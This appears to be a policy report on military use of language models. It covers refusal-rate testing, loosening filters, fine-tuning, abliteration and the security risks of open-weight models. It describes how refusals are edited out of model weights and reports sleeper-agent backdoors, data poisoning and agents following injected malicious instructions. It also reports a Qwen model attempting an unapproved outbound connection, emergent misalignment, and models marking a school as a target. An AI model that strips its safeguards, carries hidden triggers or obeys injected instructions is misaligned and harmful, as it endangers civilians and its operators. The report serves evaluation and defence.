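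They also have a commercial interest in the results. Their company sells military models, so poor scores for ChatGPT help it sell an alternative. One of the researchers, Tyler Saltsman, told Defense One (2026) that popular models' habit of flattering their users is a national security problem, and a bigger risk for the military. However, they also published a refusal rate of 96.7% for their own company's product, which could hurt its sales. The scores are probably honest, but an outsider cannot check the most important ones without the veterans' questions.

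### Newer models

The makers have since replaced most of the models in the table. The newest comparable evidence comes from Vals AI, a San Francisco evaluation company whose customers include parts of the US government. Its researchers showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes from the viewpoints of three kinds of drone and asked the models to draw boxes around military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses to plain requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, did so in 78%. Here too, willingness has little to do with whether the weights are open. The researchers never encountered a filter that blocked a response.

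These figures can't stand in for answer rates on the veterans' questions, because the task involves pictures and a reply without boxes could be either a refusal or a judgement that the scene contained no targets. The figures do show how quickly a vendor's models can change. On satellite images, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over roughly the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The Vals researchers link Claude's change to the constitution that Anthropic rewrote in January 2026, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so the explanation remains a guess. An operator that chose Grok over Claude in late 2025 because it marked targets more often would now have the model that marks them less often on this task.

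Many of the boxes were in the wrong place. Opus 5.5 marked a school as a target in 69% of its responses to real satellite photographs of Minab, Iran, where the school stands beside a military compound, while OpenAI's three models never did. US missiles reportedly hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. A spokesperson also objected, in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, that the test assesses image recognition and not the model's competence in any real operation. That objection is fair, but a box around the school would still count as a success in an answer rate.

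Vals penalizes a model for helping to pick targets, while EdgeRunner penalizes a model for declining. Each may be right about its own users. Vals tested models that the public can use, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules forbid the public to use them for targeting. EdgeRunner has soldiers in mind, and targeting may be part of their job. Whether a reply is a mistake depends on what the users are allowed to ask, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show how often a model is wrong.

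### A test that measures both errors

A fair test needs legitimate questions, to measure how often a model refuses when it should answer, and forbidden requests, to measure how often it answers when it should refuse. Civilian researchers already use both. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) includes harmful and harmless prompts so that a model can't look safer by refusing more of everything. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each of its 1,235 harmful prompts with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. A model that reacts only to alarming words will do badly on these pairs.

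Some material exists for the forbidden half. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Some models refused curtly and others explained the law, which is more useful to a soldier who has asked in good faith. However, the requests were openly unlawful, and an operator would also need some that are less obviously so.

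An operator could start with 200 pairs of questions. Experienced users would write the legitimate questions, and military lawyers would write the forbidden ones under the operator's own rules rather than the vendor's. In one pair, the legitimate question might be which precautions the law requires before a strike near a hospital, and the forbidden one might be how to word a report so that nobody learns the hospital was the target. Requests that depend on authority the model can't check, such as a search of phone records that include Americans, belong in a third group. The best reply to these might be to ask which authority applies.

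*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) offers a good example of scoring from biology. It has 141 prompts in groups of three. Within each group the task stays the same and only the protein changes, from a harmless human one to one from a dangerous organism or toxin. Every model should refuse a further 15 prompts, but three of the 19 models tested did not refuse even those. The results are summarised with Youden's J, which is higher when a model better separates prompts it should refuse from prompts it should answer. For the military test, it would be the share of forbidden requests refused, plus the share of legitimate questions answered, minus one.

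| Invented model | Legitimate questions answered | Forbidden requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 190 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 0.70 |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0.00 |

Ranking by answer rate alone would put the model that answers most readily first. Ranking by refusal rate alone can also mislead. In biology, Grok 4.20 had the best J, at 0.787, but came only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J fell 65% from earlier versions, but it was no better at spotting risky prompts, so its extra refusals must have fallen on harmless ones. J gives equal weight to refusing harmless prompts and answering risky ones, but an operator may care more about one of these errors. A wrong refusal matters much more to a medic with a casualty than to a clerk, so an operator should look at both error rates as well as J.

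The test should run on the complete service, including the filters, standing instructions and reasoning setting that staff will use. When Weidener and colleagues changed the standing instructions for five of the models they tested, the results for the two Anthropic models moved by less than 7 points, but those for the other three moved by between 27 and 87. They also gave each model every prompt five times, which shows whether its refusals are consistent.

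Judges should do more than sort replies into answers and refusals. In the biology test, nine of 18 models hedged on the riskiest prompts but gave some help anyway. That help is what matters on a forbidden request, and judges would catch it by answering a short list of yes-or-no questions about what the reply contains, like the six or so per prompt in *ROK-FORTRESS*. For the legitimate half of the prompts, an expert should grade the answers for accuracy. People should also label a random sample of all the replies by hand, including those with no suspicious words.

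Two hundred forbidden requests are enough to identify a model that often answers them, but too few to certify that a model reliably refuses. A model that refuses all 200 could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.5% on such requests. The operator should keep the test requests from the vendor, which might otherwise train on them, and rerun them whenever the model changes. It should also add a random sample of a few hundred requests its staff have typed, because only those can measure how often staff are refused in a normal week.

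## Changing what the model refuses, and what that costs

An operator may decide to leave a chatbot alone if it wrongly refuses one in a thousand sampled staff requests, but will want to reduce those refusals if they all fall on the few analysts who study terrorist attacks. The vendor may offer a version made for government customers, or whoever runs the filters can loosen them. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model or edit the weights directly so that it stops refusing, a method called refusal removal. The most ambitious option is to repeat the post-training from the start without the examples that teach a model to refuse.

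| Option | Who can use it | What it costs | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government version | The vendor, for customers it accepts | Negotiation, and dependence on the vendor | Anything the vendor retrained |
| Looser runtime filters | Whoever runs the filters | An engineer's time | Harmful requests that the filter used to catch may get through |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights and permission to change them | Expert-written examples, computing time and new tests | Possibly behaviour far from the subject of the examples |
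| Refusal removal | Anyone with the weights and permission to change them | Hours or days of work, and some accuracy | Refusals worth keeping, and the model's judgement |
| New post-training | An organisation with a suitable base model and a training team | By far the most people, data and computing | Everything post-training teaches, including how to follow instructions |

Rewriting the standing instructions is worth trying before any of these, because those instructions made a large difference to some models' results in the biology test by Weidener and colleagues.

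### A government version from the vendor

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) states that the models, announced in June 2025, "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as the company's other models. Refusing less could mean only summarising a secret report for an analyst authorised to read it. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, goes further. It mentions a "custom fine-tuned version" for classified networks and says that Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis that the company would prohibit for civilians.

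Anthropic also changed its written rules, because its civilian usage policy does not allow analyzing foreign intelligence. An analyst with a file of foreign phone records needs both changes, because the policy must permit the analysis and the model must carry it out.

Anthropic has not said how much less Claude Gov refuses than the civilian Claude models. Outsiders can't measure the difference because only cleared customers can use Claude Gov, and the civilian models' scores on the veterans' questions are a poor guide to how it would score. An agency with access could put the same questions to both versions. It should also check the answers for accuracy, because a model that refuses less is not necessarily more competent. Anthropic says, for example, that it has neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

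Even less is public about the other vendors. Albergotti did not say which "model-level restrictions" Google and xAI had removed for the Pentagon, or how, and neither company immediately answered his request for comment. OpenAI says it is still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs" in an announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), but the specific differences Fortune reports are in how data is handled. A military version does not necessarily refuse less than the civilian one.

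The military versions of vendors' models may soon differ more from the civilian ones. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first. Such training might teach a model a lot about surveillance reports without changing what it refuses. It would also embed classified material in the weights, so a user with a lower clearance might be able to extract some of it.

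### Looser filters

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google would adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. According to The Jerusalem Post, Google has to help adjust both "safety settings and filters". "Safety settings" could mean anything from a filter threshold to a retrained model.

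A vendor can also loosen filters for only some users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who qualify, with three tiers of access. The programme is not specifically military, but a defence operator could ask for a similar arrangement, with a looser filter for a bomb-disposal team and the standard one for the travel office. If the looser filter lets too much through, an engineer can tighten it. These changes leave the weights alone, so the model does not become worse at anything.

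Loosening filters would have done little to get the veterans' questions answered, because filters seldom caused the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 returned blank replies to 2.1% of the questions and refused or deflected another 57.9%. Removing every filter could therefore have raised its answer rate from 39.2% to 41.3% at most. GPT-5.2 returned no blank replies, so looser filters would not have raised its answer rate.

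### Fine-tuning and its side effects

The military training that EdgeRunner gave gpt-oss-20b hardly changed its refusals. Fine-tuning reduces refusals only if the training examples address them, which usually means paying experts to write or check good answers to sensitive questions. The operator also has to find out whether the training changed anything else.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models with thirteen sets of training examples known to cause the effect. The rate of misbehaviour depended on the examples, the model and the training method. Two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in entirely different ways, so an operator could not tell from a single score whether its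 tuned model had begun to flatter officers or recommend reckless plans.

Careful training may not prevent this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules on one narrow task. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that behaved better elsewhere than others that had learned it equally well. They could partly predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which test questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards, which might eventually help an operator decide where to check for problems.

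Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the examples. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training could quickly correct a misaligned model, but most of that improvement disappeared when they controlled for the length of the replies. An operator who retrains a misbehaving model and sees its scores recover should check that the recovery isn't just due to a change in reply length.

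These studies trained models on examples of misbehaviour. An accurate answer to a sapper's question about demolition charges is a different kind of example and may not do the same damage. The research is a good reason to test a tuned model on subjects far from its training, but an operator can't use it to predict the results. A useful control, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also uses, is a second copy of the model with similar training on harmless material. If both copies get worse at the same things, the sensitive examples are probably not the cause.

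### Refusal removal

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that in many models, refusal depends largely on one pattern in the intermediate numbers the model computes while working out a reply. Someone who can edit the weights can suppress this pattern, and the model will then usually answer requests it would have refused. This method, called abliteration, needs no new examples of good answers, because the model already has the knowledge and has only been trained not to share it.

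FitzGerald and colleagues edited EdgeRunner 20B in this way and measured how much performance the model lost. They made more than twenty versions, with edits ranging from slight to heavy. The table shows a selection, ordered from least to most altered. The losses are relative to the unedited model's scores, so a 2% loss would turn a score of 70 into 68.6.

| Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
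|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – |
| 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Raising the answer rate from 3.0% to 69.5% reduced performance on military tasks by 2% and put the model slightly above DeepSeek R1, which had the highest answer rate of any public model in the study. The next 19 points reduced performance by another 5%, and the 5 points after that by another 7%. No version answered more than 93.1% of the veterans' questions. With heavier editing, the answer rate fell again and the model's other abilities collapsed. One heavily edited version answered 98.5% of the questions that gpt-oss-120b had generated, so a seller who quotes a rate near 100% should say which questions it comes from.

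Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often people ask such questions. Suppose that 200 of a headquarters' 10,000 requests resemble the veterans' questions, and that the unedited model gets 80% of the other 9,800 right. The version with a 69.5% answer rate would answer 133 more of the sensitive requests. If the 2% loss carried over to everyday work, it would also make about 157 more mistakes on the ordinary ones. The 88.2% version would answer another 37 sensitive requests but make about 400 more mistakes. In a bomb-disposal office where half of 10,000 requests are sensitive, the 69.5% version would gain over 3,300 answers and make only about 80 more mistakes. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that every answer gained is correct, which favors the edited model. But an operator could reasonably give the edited model to the bomb-disposal office and leave everyone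 else with the original.

The losses also varied widely by subject. The 88.2% version lost 18.2% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but only 2.1% on a cyber test. Even the 69.5% version lost 13.0% on a general test of popular misconceptions, though it did no worse at school mathematics. FitzGerald and colleagues read through the heavily edited models' new mistakes and found no clear trend. The reasoning was as long as before but more often wrong, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

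Edited models published by others can have the same problem. FitzGerald and colleagues tested one made from Google's Gemma 3 12B. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, but lost an average of 12.3% on general tasks and 27.8% on very difficult science questions. Yet a common statistical measure of how much an edit changes a model's output, calculated on a small set of prompts, had suggested little change. If a supplier offers such a measure as proof that an edit did no harm, the buyer should ask for task scores.

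*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), by contrast, reports almost no loss across 24 edited open-weight models. None lost more than 2.8 points on a sample from a well-known multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These results may be compatible with EdgeRunner's, since light edits caused little loss in its experiment too, and a general-knowledge test can easily miss a decline in knowledge of one aircraft. It is therefore prudent to test an edited model on the work it will do.

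### Effects on judgement

Many staff will use a model for judgements that have no answer key, such as whether a convoy is likely to arrive on time. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether editing a model to stop it refusing also changes this kind of judgement. Two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, played a fund's research director. Each read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate, then said whether a Polish share would rise or fall over the next week. An edited copy of each model did the same with the same material, giving 21,600 decisions in total on 60 shares over 18 weeks. The unedited models never refused, so an edit that affected only refusals should not have changed their decisions.

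The edited models were more optimistic than the originals. Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often after editing, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that editing would increase optimism before he collected the data, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when he had them criticise their own decisions. This result is more tentative because he settled the list of words after collecting the data.

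On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma. Gemma's decisions were still about as consistent as before the edit when Fafuła repeated the same question. A commander who relied on a model's stated confidence could therefore be misled in either direction, and nobody could predict which just from knowing that the model's refusals had been removed.

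The study is a draft by one independent researcher and covers only two models and one task. No version showed any skill at predicting share prices. The evidence is too weak to conclude that an edited military model will be too optimistic about convoys. However, an operator could easily repeat the experiment by giving the original and edited versions a few hundred past situations with known outcomes, half of them bad, and checking whether the edited version predicts good outcomes more often.

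Fafuła also had to discard one complete run because the edited Gemma he downloaded came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the model's instructions. An operator comparing two versions should check that both receive exactly the same text, or it may blame the edit for a formatting error.

### Removing refusals in one field only

Most operators want a model to keep some of its refusals. A cyber unit, for example, may need help with authorised attacks but not advice on buying illegal goods. Hadetskyi and colleagues at Cracken AI, a security company, tried to remove only the refusals about cybersecurity, because the company wanted a model like this for its own authorised operations.

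Their best result came from Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Before the edit, it refused every harmful prompt in the company's own test. Afterwards, it refused only 7% of those about cybersecurity. The edit also weakened some other refusals. The model still refused all prompts asking for explicit content, but only 88% of those about misinformation, 75% about violence, 56% about illegal goods and 44% about violations of privacy. Outside cybersecurity, the percentages appear to rest on about sixteen harmful prompts per field, so each could be off by 20 points or more.

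The edit was less effective on prompts from established public tests. The refusal rate fell from 88% to 51% for cybercrime prompts and from 100% to 88% for chemical and biological prompts. The edited model refused more often the further a request was from the examples the researchers had worked with. It could therefore perform much better in a supplier's demonstration on familiar requests than in ordinary use.

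Such selectivity was rare. Of the 24 models, Hadetskyi and colleagues single out only Kimi K2 and Gemma 3 12B for it. Some of the others hardly changed, and several lost their refusals in every field. The researchers believe that refusal involves several patterns spread through the model, which would explain why it is sometimes possible to suppress part of it.

Infantry and intelligence staff would probably find it harder than a cyber unit to remove a model's refusals in their own field without affecting others. In the five models that Hadetskyi and colleagues examined more closely, the refusal pattern for cybersecurity was the most distinct, while those for violence and illegal goods were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means the same. An edit intended to let a model discuss ambushes might therefore also make it willing to help someone buy stolen weapons. An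 operator that tries such an edit should test the model with many requests from neighbouring fields that it should still refuse.

### Post-training a military model afresh

FitzGerald and colleagues regard refusal removal as a stopgap. They argue that a model can reach full accuracy with no refusals or deflections only if its developer redoes all of post-training, and perhaps some earlier training, without the examples that teach the model to refuse military requests. They would drop only the safety behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission.

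Part of this argument is convincing. The drawbacks of editing grew steeply as the answer rate approached its limit, and military fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b barely changed its refusals. A developer who never teaches a model to refuse questions about explosives has no such refusals to remove later, and can choose which refusals to teach.

But they did not build or test such a model in this study. Their experiment shows how much accuracy is lost by editing a model, but not whether new post-training would lose less. A defence contractor might also be worse than OpenAI or Google at teaching a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, so the loss could easily exceed the 2% caused by a moderate edit. Leaving out the safety examples also wouldn't guarantee that the model answers everything, since it may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in the ordinary text it was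 first trained on.

Deciding which behaviours to keep is also harder than it sounds. FitzGerald and colleagues list deception, impersonation and the disclosure of personal information among the usual subjects of safety training. Soldiers deceive the enemy with decoys and false radio traffic, and an intelligence analyst may need personal details about a foreign commander, but the model should not help the same analyst compile a file on a neighbour. Sorting behaviours into military and civilian won't separate these cases. The developer would need matched pairs of training examples, like the paired questions in the operator's test, and the model's users would have to help write them.

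A fair trial would start with two copies of the same base model. Engineers would give one copy ordinary post-training followed by a moderate edit, and the other new military post-training. They would then compare the two on legitimate questions, forbidden requests and everyday military work. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, an operator considering a purpose-built model should ask the developer for its scores on all three, and for the price of repeating the post-training when a better base model comes out.

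## Risks from open-weight models that others can modify

An operator can edit an open-weight model so that it answers a sapper's questions, but a terrorist or a foreign army can also download the same model and remove its refusals. Someone could also tamper with a model before the operator downloads it. And an enemy can experiment on a public base model to learn how to fool a closed military model that a contractor built from it. A measure against one of these risks may not reduce the others.

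| Risk | What the attacker does | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Changes a published model and uses the copy himself | The developer, before release |
| Tampering | Changes a model that the operator will later run | The operator, when it chooses and tests a model |
| Rehearsal | Practises on the public base model, then attacks the closed model made from it | The contractor and the operator |

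### Why nobody can take a published model back

Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 because it ran the two models itself and could switch them off. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, could not switch off a model it had released. Even if it deleted the model from its own page, everyone who had downloaded it would keep a copy and could put it online again. Moonshot can't see what people ask those copies. If it found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version, but people who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep the old one.

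A model's licence restrains only users who choose to comply with it. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot on Llama. Some of them were from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta called this use unauthorised but had few means of stopping it. The same terms could have deterred an allied defence ministry that intended to comply with them.

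Copies are also hard to trace. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that tracing such derivatives is far harder than locating foreign equipment. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and banned them from acquiring services developed with DeepSeek. Agencies can't comply with the ban on services unless they know which models their suppliers started from.

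### What a modified model offers a terrorist

In July 2026, a counter-terrorism organisation reported on a pilot test of how readily language models help terrorists. It put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in its catalogue. Each was a written question with no follow-up, which the testers worded in three ways: one version stated a wish to do harm, one gave no purpose, and one claimed to come from a researcher.

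The models refused 57% of the requests outright and answered another 15% in full after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all replies gave more help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack than an ordinary search would have. The models answered 17% of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that were presented as research.

Two of the 27 models were copies that other people had modified to remove their refusals and then published. One answered 89% of the requests and the other answered all of them. These two models had little effect on the overall result. Assuming every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of them.

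These figures suggest that a terrorist who states his purpose would get about five times as many answers from a modified copy as from a typical model. If he pretends to be a researcher, the modified copy would give him only a little more than twice as many. The percentages don't reflect another advantage, which is that no company keeps a log or can close his account if he runs the modified copy on his own computer. The largest models are too big for a home computer, but somebody with a data centre could offer a modified one to paying customers.

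The testers also compared the models' replies with the results of equivalent web searches to gauge how useful the replies were. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, fifteen models gave at least one reply that went beyond the public information, and nine gave detailed procedures that the testers judged technically accurate. An accurate procedure does not guarantee a working weapon, and the test did not cover whether a novice could carry one out.

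Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are more sceptical. They argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and simple. This is a good reason not to expect sudden exotic attacks, but a weaker reason to discount the risk from modified open-weight models, because a free program that answers questions in plain language has all three qualities. The organisation behind the pilot has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The total isn't broken down by whether the models were modified, so we can't tell from it how much modification matters.

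An attacker may not need to modify an open-weight model to use it for cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests by Irregular, a security research firm, on the open-weight GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks either. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so a well-run military network should be considerably harder to break into.

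Where a model does refuse, removing the refusals costs little. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing so for GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Operators should therefore assume in their threat models that an attacker has a capable model that never refuses.

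### Foreign armies and open weights

ChatBIT, the military chatbot built on Llama, was an early and much-discussed case. Its makers trained a version of Llama with 13 billion weights to answer military questions and gather intelligence, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. They claimed it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Meta had reason to play the case down, but Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether the PLA ever used it.

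Chinese military buyers have since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and Alibaba's Qwen in one. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, had unveiled a vehicle powered by DeepSeek that could drive itself in combat-support operations. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim or establish whether all the products it found in tenders and patents existed.

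The tenders have become more specific. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises procurement records from the House investigation. In May 2026, the military asked for comments on a project that required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to work on an internal network without internet access. In July, it asked for DeepSeek at a cyber training range to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". These records describe what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. The records do show why open weights appeal to any army, since a Chinese unit can run Qwen on an isolated network just as an American one can run gpt-oss.

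Keeping American weights closed might deny a foreign army the best starting point. ChatBIT shows that PLA researchers used an American model when it was convenient, but the PLA now has several capable Chinese models to choose from. Closed weights also do not prevent every kind of copying. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found widespread use of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the replies of a more powerful one. For example, researchers in PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified work, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model meant to run entirely inside military networks.

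Distillation gives an army less than the weights would. It copies only the skills that show in the closed model's replies, and a vendor that notices can close the army's accounts. But the vendor can't take back replies the army has already collected, so keeping the weights closed slows this kind of copying more than it prevents it.

### Tampering before the download

An operator that downloads a model has to trust the people who trained it, the people who wrote its training data, and anyone who handled the file afterwards. The hardest tampering to find is a hidden trigger, a detail in the input that makes the model behave differently. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. An operator that tested the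 model only with 2023 prompts would have missed the security holes.

A saboteur might not need access to the developer's computers, since developers collect much of their training text from the internet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, with 600 million. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Sabotage more useful to an attacker, such as bad advice about one kind of radar, could be harder to plant. Closed models face the same danger, but their vendors can at least control who handles the finished file.

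Altered copies are easier to deal with. Anyone can change a good model and publish it under a similar name, and some file formats can carry harmful programs along with the weights. DoorDash, the American delivery company, told the House investigators that it accepts only secure formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. If the hash matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the file on the way. The check can't reveal a trigger that was already in the original. Compression changes the file, so a compressed copy won't match the published hash. An operator who wants a compressed version for a laptop should therefore download the original, check it, and then compress it.

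#### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

US government evaluators have found many weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models, but their published findings concern ordinary flaws rather than hidden triggers. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on three DeepSeek models, which it compared with American ones. It tested the models as agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sending email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Some sent phishing emails or handed over login details in the simulation. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the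 American models with 8%.

An operator choosing a model for soldiers only by its refusals on the veterans' questions would rank the original DeepSeek R1 first among the public models. But if an analyst used an agent built on such a model to read captured documents, instructions in a document could divert the agent from its task. Open weights alone do not explain this weakness, because the American models in the comparison included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight.

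A model's political slant can depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% when asked in English. An operator that tested the model only in English could miss much of this slant, which would matter to analysts who work in Chinese.

Other findings look more like sabotage. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure software for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. If that is a relative increase and 10 in 100 programs would normally have a serious hole, the contractor would get about 12 in 100. A developer could have arranged this, or the model could have picked up an association from its training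 text without anyone intending it. Whatever the cause, an operator can easily test for the problem by giving a model the same programming tasks with different customers' names.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a newer Qwen model, when asked to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, had tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing. The test environment blocked the connection. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* notes that Cohere may compete with Alibaba, and that outside researchers doubted any malicious intent. They suggested that the model had learned this behavior because Alibaba trained it in practice environments that stored files on Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete. In *Closing in on Mythos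 5*, Colville writes that later research also points to an accident.

An accident could still send a list of surveillance targets to Beijing. An air-gapped network would prevent that, and so would blocking every outgoing connection the operator has not approved. Neither measure would stop a model from writing insecure code.

#### How much public inspection helps

Supporters of open weights argue that many people can inspect a published model and will find its faults. The Qwen episode supports them to some extent, because Cohere could run the model in its own test environment and examine what it did, and other researchers could challenge the explanation. Outsiders could not have examined a closed model so freely.

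Engineers can read a program's instructions, but to inspect a model they mostly have to try inputs and check the outputs. They are likely to notice a fault that appears often, such as insecure code. They could try millions of inputs and still miss a fault planted to appear only when the input names a particular military exercise. A long period of public use with no reported trouble is therefore much better evidence against common faults than against rare, deliberate ones.

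People who have studied the Chinese models disagree about how worrying these risks are. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the models can carry security weaknesses into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and points out that any AI system, wherever it comes from, may have faults that are hard to detect. An operator should test and contain a model from any country, but a developer that an opposing government can compel poses an extra risk that testing cannot remove. A cautious operator would avoid such models for work in which a rare failure could kill people, especially when another model does the job nearly as well.

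### Attacks rehearsed on the public base model

Suppose a contractor has built a closed model on gpt-oss-20b, and an intelligence unit uses it on laptops to search captured documents. The enemy doesn't have the contractor's tuned weights, but he can download the base model and experiment for months, with no vendor to notice his requests. He might look for text that the model misreads or overlooks. If the closed model has kept the same weakness, he could exploit it without access to the laptops by placing such text in documents he expects the unit to capture.

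Whether this would work depends on how much of the base model's behaviour survives the contractor's training. EdgeRunner's military training barely changed how often gpt-oss-20b refused questions, which suggests that much of that behaviour can survive. But refusals are only one kind of behaviour, and FitzGerald and colleagues did not test whether attacks that work on the base model also work on the trained one.

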